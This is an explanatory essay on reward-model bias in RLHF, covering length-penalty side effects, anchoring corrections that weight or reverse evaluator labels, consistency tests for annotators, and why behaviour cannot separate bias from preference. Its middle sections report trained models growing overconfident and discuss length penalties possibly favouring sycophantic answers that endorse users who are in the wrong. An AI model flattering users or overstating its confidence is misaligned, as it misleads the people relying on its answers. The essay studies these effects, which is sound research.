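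Now the developer removes the length bonus. Hedged answers score 0.2 lower than the rest, and with a KL penalty of 0.1, ideal training cuts their share to 12%. The evaluators were already biased against hedging, but this bias only affected the system once the developer corrected for length.

Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of side effect reward bias substitution. The covariance formula for agreement shows when to expect it. If a developer subtracts k points per word, the early change in any behaviour g shifts by

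−(k/λ) × Cov₀(g, length)

where λ is the strength of the KL penalty and Cov₀ is the covariance among the starting model's answers. Behaviours that accompany long answers become rarer and those that accompany short answers become more common, compared with training without the correction. The same applies to true reward. The correction helps a system whose longer answers tend to be worse and harms one whose longer answers tend to be better.

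Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always tell these cases apart. They construct four starting models and give them the same reward model, length correction and test answers. Every test score is then identical in all four cases, even if the testers know the true reward of each test answer. Yet after training, the correction has four different results:

- True reward rises, with no side effect.
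- True reward rises, but another unwanted feature changes.
- True reward falls, and another unwanted feature changes.
- True reward falls, with no side effect.

The difference comes from how length relates to other qualities in each starting model's own answers, which the fixed test set doesn't contain. According to a second theorem, measuring true reward and all the unwanted features on the trained systems' outputs is enough to tell the four apart. This is almost true by definition, because those measurements define the results.

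The term "substitution" also covers more than its name suggests, because it applies whenever another unwanted feature changes and true reward doesn't improve. In the proof's example, the second feature becomes rarer rather than more common.

### A length penalty in a real training run

To look for the effect in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward and ran each setting four times. They then asked the trained models trivia questions and had them state how confident they were in each answer.

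| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The larger penalty shortened answers by a sixth, as intended, but trivia accuracy fell by 15 points. The model's stated confidence also became a poorer guide to correctness. Given one correct and one wrong answer, the chance that the model had stated more confidence in the correct one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the penalty did not cause these declines, and the multiple-choice test would not have detected them.

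Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to a change in what training rewards. Models often hedge at length when they are unsure, and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. In Fein and colleagues' tests, adding a hedge to correct answers reduced reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A length penalty further rewards models for dropping their hedges.

The harm to trivia accuracy is better established than this explanation. Stated confidence rose by only four points, so most of the growth in overconfidence came from more wrong answers. A model under pressure to be brief might also skip reasoning it needs, in which case the penalty would harm accuracy directly rather than by shifting the model to another bias. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward for confidence had increased, and they used only one language model, one reward model and one set of training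 prompts. The size of the harm is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for trivia accuracy under the larger penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

### Corrections that pass one test and fail another

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections, one by Fein and colleagues and one by Huang and colleagues, by having reward models pick the best of 64 answers. Huang and colleagues' method fits a smooth curve of score against length across answers to many prompts, then subtracts the curve from the scores. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037.

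But picking the best answer involves comparing answers to the same prompt. Requests for essays may get both long answers and high scores, which raises the overall correlation between length and score without affecting which essay is picked. The table therefore shows correlations among answers to the same prompt. The win rates compare each corrected model's choices with the original model's, controlling for length, so a figure above 50% means the correction helped.

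| Reward model | Original correlation | After subtracting curve | After removing direction | Win rate, curve | Win rate, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

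Subtracting the curve left four of the five models with a negative correlation, and three of those correlations were stronger than the original ones. On mathematics problems, the subtraction reduced the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing the direction worked better for most models. But AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices got worse even as its correlation moved close to zero, so a weaker correlation doesn't guarantee better answers.

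Most of the win rates are close to 50%, and the length-controlled measure is imperfect. The comparison may also favour Fein and colleagues' method, because several of the researchers who made the comparison also developed that method, and they did not tune the rival method for each reward model.

### Modelling one bias and leaving the rest as noise

A developer could add a length term to the Bradley-Terry formula and treat all other errors as random. But if evaluators also dislike hedging, those other errors still depend on something the reward model can detect. If hedged answers also tend to be longer, the formula will underestimate how much evaluators like long answers, since some long answers lose comparisons because they hedge.

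Penalising length could also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty would favour them, other things being equal. When the researchers separately asked the models for a simple verdict on who was at fault, they found no reliable link between the verdict and the length of the answer. Their training run also showed no significant change in sycophancy, so the risk remains hypothetical.

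Correcting several biases together reduces the problem. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, considers length alongside paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. But a bias not on the list, such as one against hedging, can still grow during training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying each correction on at least two different starting models and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the results.

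Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 earlier studies of bias correction, and none reported enough to rule out substitution, in which a correction partly exchanges one bias for another. In five of the studies, true reward fell in at least one setting, though in two of those the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the method. Another twelve reported better results after training but didn't check adequately for side effects. Those corrections may well have been worthwhile even if some substitution occurred.

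## Can anchoring and similar errors be handled by trusting doubtful comparisons less?

A developer can estimate a length bonus and subtract it because a program can count words, but there is no similar count for whether a first impression swayed an evaluator. The developer can instead give less weight to comparisons that look unreliable. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that means lowering β for those comparisons only, instead of fitting one β for each person or type of feedback.

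### Two kinds of anchoring

An evaluator can anchor on whichever answer comes first, or on something in the prompt itself.

*Anchor-proofness in Voting* (Fioravanti and Terzopoulou, 2026) shows that presentation order alone can reverse a group's decision. In its model, voters see options one at a time and approve each one that is acceptable and better than everything they have seen so far. They can't withdraw an approval later. If five voters find projects A and B acceptable, but two prefer A and three prefer B, then A gets more approvals when it is shown first (five to three), and B gets more when it is shown first (five to two).

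| Order | Approvals for A | Approvals for B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees their favourite first | 2 | 3 |
| Everyone sees A first | 5 | 3 |

The voters' preferences are the same in both rows. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove that the only voting rules immune to this effect are those that pick the same winner whatever the votes. Under any other rule, there is some situation in which changing one person's ballot changes the result. The proof gives that person preferences that lead them to cast one ballot under one presentation order and the other ballot under another. One anchored voter can therefore be enough to change the winner, so no rule that takes votes into account can guarantee protection.

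Randomising the order helps on average. If a coin toss decides what each of the five voters sees first, B expects 4 approvals and A expects 3.5, but A still wins outright 19% of the time. With 200 voters who prefer A and 300 who prefer B, A wins only about three times in a million. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou doubt that randomising is good enough for elections, where a single result is binding. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so random ordering turns this kind of anchoring into noise that can average out. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou's model is a better fit for evaluators who rate answers one by one than for those who read both answers before choosing.

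Randomising the order of the answers doesn't help when the anchor is in the prompt. Suppose a patient's chart mentions asthma, but the symptoms point to heart failure. An evaluator who anchors on the chart prefers the answer that says asthma, whichever answer comes first. The reward model also receives the chart as input, so it can learn to favour answers that repeat the chart's diagnosis.

Varying the anchor from prompt to prompt doesn't cancel the error either. Suppose a bridge is 500 metres long, and one prompt mentions a guess of 200 metres while another mentions 900. Evaluators lean too low on the first and too high on the second, but both times they favour the answer closer to the guess, and a reward model can learn that pattern.

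### Lowering β when a judge suspects bias

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, which Horter, Markham and colleagues published in May 2026, tests a method for errors of this second kind. An AI model, the judge, reads the prompt, both answers and the evaluator's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The method then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

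where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. On the larger of their two datasets, the researchers used a θ of 0.4 and a k of 30. A choice with a D of 0.2 then has a β of almost one, a choice at the threshold has a β of 0.5, and a choice with a D of 0.6 has a β of about 0.002.

Because D depends on the answer chosen, two evaluators can get different values of β on the same question. In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. They then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second option, which can't be more probable than the first. The method gives a low β to those choices and a high β to the choices of people who avoid the mistake.

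Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions designed to provoke such mistakes. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, including anchoring, the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. CogBias has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases, after the researchers removed stereotyping. They reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one, then created three labels favoring the biased answer for every one favoring the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train a language model, Mistral-7B, with reinforcement learning.

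Before this training, Mistral-7B answered 42.4% of the CogBias test questions correctly. The table shows its accuracy afterwards, for different mixtures of labels.

| Correct labels to biased labels | β fixed at one | Varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased labels outnumbered unbiased ones three to one, the researchers also tried fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and giving each question a random β. All of these left accuracy at about 2%. On BRU, the varying β reached 49.2% accuracy, compared with 9% to 10% for the alternatives and about 41% before training. BRU had only 21 test questions, and the gain over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

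The method also raised the accuracy of another language model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% to 60.0% on CogBias. Mistral-7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a separate test about common misconceptions, hardly changed. But training also rewarded answers in the required format, so some of the gain over the untrained models may come from learning the format.

### Why every fixed β failed

Let d be the reward model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the biased one. For one correct label and three biased ones, the training loss is

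−log σ(β₁·d) − 3·log σ(−β₂·d)

where β₁ applies to the correct label and β₂ to the biased ones. At d = 0 the slope of this loss is (3β₂ − β₁)/2. The loss curves upward everywhere, so its minimum lies at a positive d only if the slope at zero is negative, which requires

β₁ > 3β₂

The reward model therefore ranks the correct answer first only if the one label favoring it counts more than three times as much as each of the three biased labels. A fixed β weights all four labels equally, so the biased labels outweigh the correct one. A random β for each question gives the same result, because it applies equally to all four labels.

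Lowering a fixed β only rescales the scores. The biased answer leads by log 3, about 1.1, when β is 1 and by 11 when β is 0.1. Reinforcement learning then amplifies the majority's preference, so labels that were right 25% of the time produced a model that was right less than 2% of the time.

Evenly split labels are exactly at the threshold and contain no information about which answer is better. The 47.9% in the first row is therefore close to chance, and isn't evidence that a fixed β resists a moderate bias. Horter and colleagues didn't test mixtures with a minority of biased labels, where a fixed β should rank most pairs correctly.

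Whether real evaluators are right more often than wrong depends on the kind of question. In Sharma and colleagues' study of misconceptions, crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but most people choose the wrong answer to the Linda question. Even evaluators who are right on 90% of all pairs could be wrong on three-quarters of the pairs that contain an anchor. A reward model that can recognise those pairs can learn the mistake.

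### How much depends on the judge

The labels in this experiment were constructed rather than chosen by evaluators. Every question had the same ratio of biased to correct labels, so the labels contained no information about which questions people find hard or which evaluators are careful. The information that the majority was wrong came from the judge.

Horter and colleagues say that their system learned to avoid biases without privileged information, but this claim is too strong for CogBias. The judge, a small model (Mistral-7B-Instruct), was consistently wrong about the direction of some biases. The researchers used 20 examples of each bias with known answers to find these cases, and reversed the judge's scores in those cases. They also chose θ and k by checking how well the resulting reward model separated correct answers from biased ones. After these steps, the judge identified the biased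 answer in 82.2% of pairs, almost the same as the 82.7% accuracy of the language model trained on evenly split labels.

The average also combines very large gains with almost none. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, varying β raised the language model's accuracy by more than 80 percentage points over a fixed β. For the four biases where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point.

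A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the judge is always confident, so that β is close to zero or one, and the reward model learns a single lesson about each type of bias. If the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions, it keeps the one correct label on each of those 80 and the three biased labels on each of the other 20. The reward model then sees 80 correct labels and 60 biased ones, and learns the right lesson. If the judge is right on only 70, it keeps 70 correct labels and 90 biased ones. The break-even point is 75%. In general, the judge has to be right more often than the evaluators are wrong. With five biased labels for every correct one, that means more than 83% of the time, which may be why accuracy fell to 53.5%.

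This casts doubt on Horter and colleagues' conclusion that the method tolerates a noisy judge. They added random errors to the judge's scores until it was right only 57% of the time, and found that the average benefit to β when the judge was right was slightly larger than the average damage when it was wrong. But they didn't retrain the models with these scores, and the measure doesn't account for biased labels outnumbering correct ones three to one. They also note that even a useless judge did no further damage, but accuracy was already close to zero under a fixed β, so it could hardly fall further.

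A good judge may not be enough either. On BRU, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking identified the biased answer 98% of the time, but the trained language model was right only about half the time. The small number of training questions is a likely reason. On anchoring questions from CogBias, the BRU-trained model got 44.3% right, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model. That is some evidence of transfer, but both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

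Ordinary preference data would raise another difficulty, because many real pairs contain either no biased answer or two. Every pair in the experiment contained exactly one, and the CogBias judge had to identify it. If the judge finds no difference between the answers and gives each a D of 0.5, the CogBias settings produce a β of about 0.05 whichever answer the evaluator chose. The method would then largely ignore unbiased comparisons unless the developer changed the threshold.

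### Doubting the question or doubting the answer

Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, adjust the Bradley-Terry model for how well an evaluator can be expected to judge each comparison. In a setting where evaluators were likely to be unreliable, their preference models gave factuality more weight than existing methods did. The researchers present this as a complement to other remedies, such as asking only easy questions or giving evaluators an AI assistant. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) takes the related approach of interpreting feedback in light of what evaluators believe the AI did.

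According to Horter and colleagues, the method of Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan estimates difficulty from signals such as the time an evaluator spends, or from a model's prediction. It therefore gives the same weight to a comparison whichever answer the evaluator picks. Horter and colleagues tested weights of this kind on BRU:

| What determines β | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed at one) | 9.9% |
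| The question only | 9.4% |
| The chosen answer only | 54.6% |
| Both | 50.2% |

Weights that depended only on the question had no effect, as expected from the threshold, because they reduce the influence of correct and biased labels equally. But this was not a fair test of Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan's idea, which requires some questions that people judge well. Every question in this dataset had the same three-to-one majority for the wrong answer.

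Suppose instead that evaluators compare accurate and inaccurate answers to 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. They prefer the accurate answer on 90 of the easy questions but only 30 of the hard ones, or 60% overall. If each hard comparison counts a tenth as much as an easy one, the accurate answer wins about 85% of the weighted total. The reward model can learn from the easy questions that accuracy matters and apply this to the hard ones, if it can recognise accurate answers to them. If evaluators were wrong three times in four on both kinds of question, the accurate answer would win 25% of the total however the two kinds were weighted.

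So doubting the question requires less outside knowledge, because nobody has to say which answer is wrong. Doubting the answer can work even when every question misleads most evaluators, but only if a judge is already better informed than they are.

### Learning whom to trust from the comparisons

Instead of using a judge, some methods look for evaluators who disagree with the rest. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn a trust value for each evaluator along with the reward. This value replaces β in the formula but can be negative, in which case the learner reverses that evaluator's choices. Reversing the choices can be better than ignoring them, because someone who is consistently wrong is as informative as someone who is consistently right. In a simulated walking task with 500 comparisons, two reliable and three random evaluators produced a return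 of 263. Replacing one random evaluator with an adversarial one, who tended to prefer the worse option, raised the return to 533.

Horter and colleagues' β never falls below zero, so their method can ignore a biased choice but not reverse it.

Learning how much to trust each evaluator is subject to the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because reversing the signs of all rewards and trust values leaves the predictions unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues start all rewards at zero, so the majority of evaluators determines the direction. In their simulations, the method learned the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable evaluators and one adversarial one, but in none with one reliable evaluator and three adversarial ones.

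Anchoring creates a further problem, because the same person may be reliable on most questions but wrong when the prompt contains an anchor. A single trust value per person can't represent this, and Hosseini and colleagues leave situation-dependent trust to future work.

*Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates how reliable each evaluator is and how likely each label is to match an underlying consensus. Suppose evaluators are right 80% of the time, but three in four labels favour the biased answer, so the current model gives that answer a 75% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, a label for the biased answer is then 92% likely to be right, and a label for the correct answer only 57%. A learner that weights labels by these probabilities will give more weight to the mistaken majority, which is the opposite of what Horter and colleagues' judge does.

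### Who decides that a preference is a mistake?

The language model acting as judge can overrule three evaluators out of four, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a model determine the truth despite people's explicit feedback risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that people may accept a model's answers with little questioning, so developers shouldn't unthinkingly pass human biases on to it.

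The reply is convincing for the Linda question, because the laws of probability determine the answer and most people who get it wrong would presumably want an AI system to get it right. It is less convincing for the sunk cost fallacy, another of the biases in BRU. Someone who prefers to finish a project because of what they have already spent may be reasoning badly, or may care about keeping a promise to the people who paid for it. A judge that sees only the choice can't easily tell which.

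The experiments that Horter and colleagues rely on also show only that people in general are prone to a bias. Determining whether it influenced a particular choice depends on the judge, which performed close to chance for several biases.

Disagreement between evaluators is often a poor sign of error as well. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement in human-labelled datasets into ten categories. Most disagreements came from factors such as an underspecified task or the style of a response, which challenges the assumption that disagreement is simple noise. If a prompt doesn't specify how long an answer should be, two evaluators can choose differently without either being wrong. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenter's choices could override valid preferences when people don't share a single objective.

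Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences that a bias may hide. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that many annotation responses don't express a genuine preference. If so, lowering β on those responses doesn't override anyone's preference, but it doesn't recover one either. The paper recommends adding checks to preference datasets to distinguish people who disagree from people who have no settled view.

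Using a fixed β isn't neutral, because the majority's mistakes then determine what the system learns. A developer could reduce the paternalism by returning suspect comparisons to the evaluators with an explanation of the possible bias and lowering β only if they change their minds. This would cost more, and evaluators might defer to the judge even when it was wrong.

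## Which signs show that the noise assumption has failed, and which failures leave none?

Developers rarely know in advance whether their evaluators' errors are random, but they can look for signs by comparing the labels with the pattern random errors would produce.

| Test | What random error predicts | Sign of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question twice | People match their own earlier choices about as often as they match each other's | People match themselves much more often |
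| Swap the order of the answers | Each answer wins equally often in either position | One position has an advantage |
| Look for circular preferences | Large majorities never form a circle | Most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Check the reward model's prediction errors | Errors average zero in every subset | Errors vary with length, agreement or annotator |
| Refit β on different subsets | β stays about the same | β changes a lot or turns negative |
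| Optimise harder and track an independent score | Any gap between the scores narrows as evaluators add labels | The gap remains however many labels they add |

### Repeats, order and circles

The Bradley-Terry formula treats every judgement as an independent random draw. If evaluators prefer A 73% of the time, one person will make the same choice twice with a probability of 0.73² + 0.27², or 61%, and two different people will agree equally often. If people instead repeat their own choices 90% of the time but agree with each other only 61% of the time, their choices depend on something stable about each person, such as a taste or a bias. More labels from the same few people won't average that out.

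Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use repeated questions to detect carelessness. In their model, an annotator gives full attention to a share η of the questions and answers the rest by tossing a coin. Even an attentive annotator sometimes changes their mind, which the model represents with a number δ. The chance that two answers to the same question match is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

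When δ is 0.1, this is 95% for someone who always pays attention and 50% for someone who never does. About ten repeats are enough to tell them apart.

A steady bias passes this test easily. The evaluator from earlier sections adds 0.5 to an answer's appeal for every 100 words. If the worse of two answers is 1,000 words longer and the true gap is 1, this evaluator picks the worse answer 98% of the time, so it makes the same choice twice 96% of the time. An unbiased evaluator with the same β would make the same choice twice only 61% of the time, so it would look less reliable.

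Swapping the order of the answers is a better test of bias because hardly anyone thinks an answer deserves to win for appearing first. In the earlier example, A won 88% of comparisons when it came first and 50% when it came second. With 100 comparisons in each order, the standard error of that 38-point difference is about six points, so the bias toward the first answer would be obvious, but this test doesn't detect any other kind of bias.

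Circular preferences need more care, since random error produces many of them in individual judgements. If three answers are equally good, one person's three comparisons form a circle a quarter of the time. If each answer is better than the next by 1 and β is 1, they form a circle 13% of the time. A circle among majorities is much stronger evidence that the noise assumption has failed. Suppose evaluators judge by accuracy unless one answer is at least 300 words longer, in which case they pick the longer one. A is the most accurate and has 200 words, B has 400, and C is the least accurate and has 600. A beats B and B beats C on accuracy, but C beats A on length, and no set of scores can reproduce all three results.

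But a circle doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, even though every individual is consistent. And a preference that adds the same amount to an answer's score for every word never produces a circle, because each answer still has a single score.

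### Checking prediction errors

For each comparison, the reward model predicts the chance that each answer wins. If the noise assumption holds, these predictions should be right on average in any large enough subset of new comparisons.

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a reward model on pooled labels from two annotators, then gives each annotator 400 new pairs chosen at random. The reward model predicts that the longer answer will win 60% of the time.

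| | Predicted wins for longer answer | Actual wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 240 | 276 | +36 |
| Second annotator | 240 | 204 | −36 |
| Both | 480 | 480 | 0 |

If the predictions were right for each annotator, the number of wins in each of the first two rows would vary with a standard deviation of at most √(400 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 10, so a difference of 36 is very unlikely to arise by chance. Even among 100 annotators, a difference that large would turn up by chance only about 2% of the time. The developer can conclude that the two annotators treat length differently, but can't tell whether the first overrates long answers or the second underrates them.

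A developer who looked only at the total in the bottom row would have seen no sign of a problem. If both annotators had shared the first one's preference for length, the reward model would have learned to predict 276 wins for each, and every difference in the table would be close to zero.

So this check works best for factors missing from the reward model's input, such as who made the judgement, when, or in which order the answers appeared. The input does contain information about length and agreement with the user, so the model can learn evaluators' biases towards them. If the model's errors vary with length, it hasn't fully learned how length affects the evaluators' judgements. If its errors don't vary with length, either the evaluators have no length bias or the model has learned it completely.

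Refitting β has the same weakness. A developer can use the reward model's scores to find the β that best predicts the choices in each subset of comparisons. A low value for one annotator suggests carelessness, and a negative one suggests that the annotator misread the instructions. But if the scores already include the length bonus, β will be the same whether the better answer is long or short. With known rewards, the same evaluator's β was 0.62 on a balanced set of pairs and −0.5 on pairs where the better answer was always shorter. The test is therefore much more useful on calibration tasks, though in simulations a stable β did not guarantee that the learner had found the right reward.

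A gap that appears between the reward model's score and an independent score as optimisation increases shows that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the cause. Random error can produce the gap as well as bias, as Gao and colleagues' experiments with overoptimisation showed. Collecting more labels helps to separate the two explanations, since only the random part of the error shrinks. The independent score must come from a source other than the same people's judgements, because a second reward model trained on those judgements will probably share their bias, and its score will rise along with the first.

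### Do inconsistent annotators change the result?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, applied several of these tests to existing data. In one extreme case of instability, a person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

Their broader figure for PRISM is harder to interpret. The typical person gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs, but across all annotators, the share was 54% for loosely similar prompts and 55% for identical ones. If changes in wording caused the conflicts, identical prompts should have produced fewer. Ghafouri and colleagues matched these pairs by prompt, so people may have sometimes scored different answers, which could deserve different ratings.

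Ghafouri and colleagues' other dataset came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The team found three pairs of prompts that it considered equivalent requests in different words.

| Request | Difference in average rating | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' education | 0.0 | 5.0% |
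| Finding flaws in an app | 1.1 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 14.9 | 24.2% |

Large differences were about equally common for the app and the reactor. But for the app they went in both directions and nearly cancelled, as random error would. For the reactor, people rated one wording 15 points more harmful on average, so more annotators wouldn't remove the effect. A developer who counted only the inconsistent people would miss this distinction. (The reactor prompts may not be fully equivalent, since one mentions ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdown. One researcher decided which pairs counted as equivalent.)

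The paper's best-known result is that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but its appendix supports smaller effects.

The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy. They compared how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random sets of that annotator's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that difference, or 6.6 points.

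To test the labels, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and called it harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% figure seems to be the sum of the two (28 prompts), although no developer would apply both filters at once. Each filter also removes half of the annotators, not just a few unreliable ones.

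An effect on 11% of prompts is still substantial, but it doesn't show that the filtered labels are better. Suppose five prompts on one theme range from mild to severe. Someone who rates them all 100 appears perfectly consistent, while someone who rates them 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100 appears less so, even if the second person is judging more carefully. The first person also gives higher ratings on average. The measure could therefore create some of the −0.65 correlation that Ghafouri and colleagues found between inconsistency and average rating. This is a particular concern with PluriHarms, because its prompts were chosen to span the whole range of harm.

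Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, politics and personality hardly predicted which annotators would be inconsistent, so a developer couldn't use these traits to screen applicants. They leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward model. They also point out that an annotator may consistently take "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive", which no consistency test can detect.

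The tests are fairly cheap. By the researchers' estimate, repeating 5% of the questions adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to identify someone who answers at random. But if an annotator's true rate of agreement is 80%, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of nine percentage points, so small differences between annotators mean little.

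### When annotators share a bias

Many labelling projects measure quality by how often annotators agree. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk object that people who share a bias will also agree. In the example with 1,000 extra words, two evaluators with the same length preference agree 96% of the time, compared with 61% for two unbiased ones, so a developer who paid bonuses for agreement would be rewarding the bias.

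Testing the reward model on new labels from the same people doesn't help either, because those labels contain the same bias.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for one possible shared bias. They suspect that annotators under prolonged strain, for instance from reading distressing material all day, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. This is still a hypothesis, with five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, and they report no results.

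One prediction is that an annotator's preference for such answers grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing this requires each person's work history, which companies rarely publish. A second prediction is that models trained on the affected labels will show the pattern most strongly when users write about trauma or loneliness, and hardly at all when they ask factual questions. A general preference for warmth should affect topics more evenly. The researchers would also check the labels for preferences that drift during a work session, or that change for many annotators at once after an event such as the release of new guidelines.

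These signs depend on change or contrast. If all the annotators were under the same strain from their first day and it affected every topic, there would be no drift to find.

The planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, on 200 prompts. It could establish whether the proposed measures of emotional support are reliable, but not whether annotators' strain caused any difference. GPT-4o, an AI model, made the preference judgements for the second stage, so the pilot wouldn't directly test how strain affects human annotators.

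### Why behaviour can't separate bias from preference

A shared bias can leave no sign because the reward model can learn it as part of what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this problem also arises outside reward models. They describe a person as having an actual reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

Now define an opposite planner, −p, which does with any reward what p would do with its negative:

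(−p)(R) = p(−R)

Giving this planner the opposite reward cancels the two minus signs:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A chess player who keeps winning may want to win and play well, or may want to lose and be extraordinarily bad at losing. Both pairs of goal and skill produce the same moves in every situation, so watching more games can't settle which is correct.

Preferring the simpler explanation hardly helps to choose between a planner-reward pair and its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Turning one pair into its opposite takes only a couple of minus signs, so the two programs are almost equally long.

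Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the sensible one. One is that the person wants exactly what they do, and so never makes a mistake. Another is that they want nothing and act out of fixed habit. Either can be built from a description of the behaviour with very little added. A sensible explanation needs more, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes. A preference for simplicity can therefore lead the learner away from the truth. (The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no reasonable language is like that, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.)

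Much like the first of these absurd explanations, a standard reward model treats whatever evaluators do consistently as a preference and only their inconsistencies as error.

Anchoring shows why assuming some random noise doesn't solve the problem. Suppose someone would normally pay about $40 for a lamp. Before making an offer, they hear a random number between 0 and 100, and their average offer is then $32 plus a fifth of that number. It is $36 after they hear 20 and $48 after they hear 80, and individual offers vary by a few dollars. There are three possible explanations:

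- The lamp is worth $40 to them and their errors are random.
- The lamp is worth $40 to them, but the number pulls their offers toward it.
- The lamp really is worth more to them after they hear a higher number, and their only errors are random.

With enough offers, an observer can reject the first explanation, because the offers follow the number. The other two explanations predict exactly the same offers, and the same formula describes both. The observer can therefore tell from the data that something more than noise is involved, but not whether it belongs in the planner or the reward.

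### How far do modest assumptions help?

Most people would immediately choose the second explanation, because a random number has nothing to do with what a lamp is worth. Armstrong and Mindermann call this judgement a normative assumption, meaning one that no amount of behaviour could establish, about what people want or how well they pursue it. They note that people often agree about when someone is irrational, which suggests people share many such assumptions.

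Critics can fairly reply that weak assumptions are often enough. Assuming that people do better than chance rules out the chess player who wants to lose. The Bradley-Terry model includes this assumption whenever β is positive. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, assuming that people were close to optimal let a learner infer useful rewards without knowing any of the true ones.

But this assumption lets a learner infer the direction of a preference without letting it tell the preference from a bias. Evaluators who choose long answers might value quality but overrate length, or they might value both and make only random errors. They do better than chance in both cases, but the second explanation makes them look closer to optimal, so a learner that assumes near-optimal choice will favour the explanation without the bias.

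To identify a particular bias, the developer needs an assumption about that bias. Some assumptions are easy to defend, such as that an answer's score shouldn't depend on its position on the screen or on a random number. The assumption that length should never matter is harder to defend, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Agreement with the user is a fault when the user is wrong about a fact, but on questions of taste it may be what the user reasonably wants.

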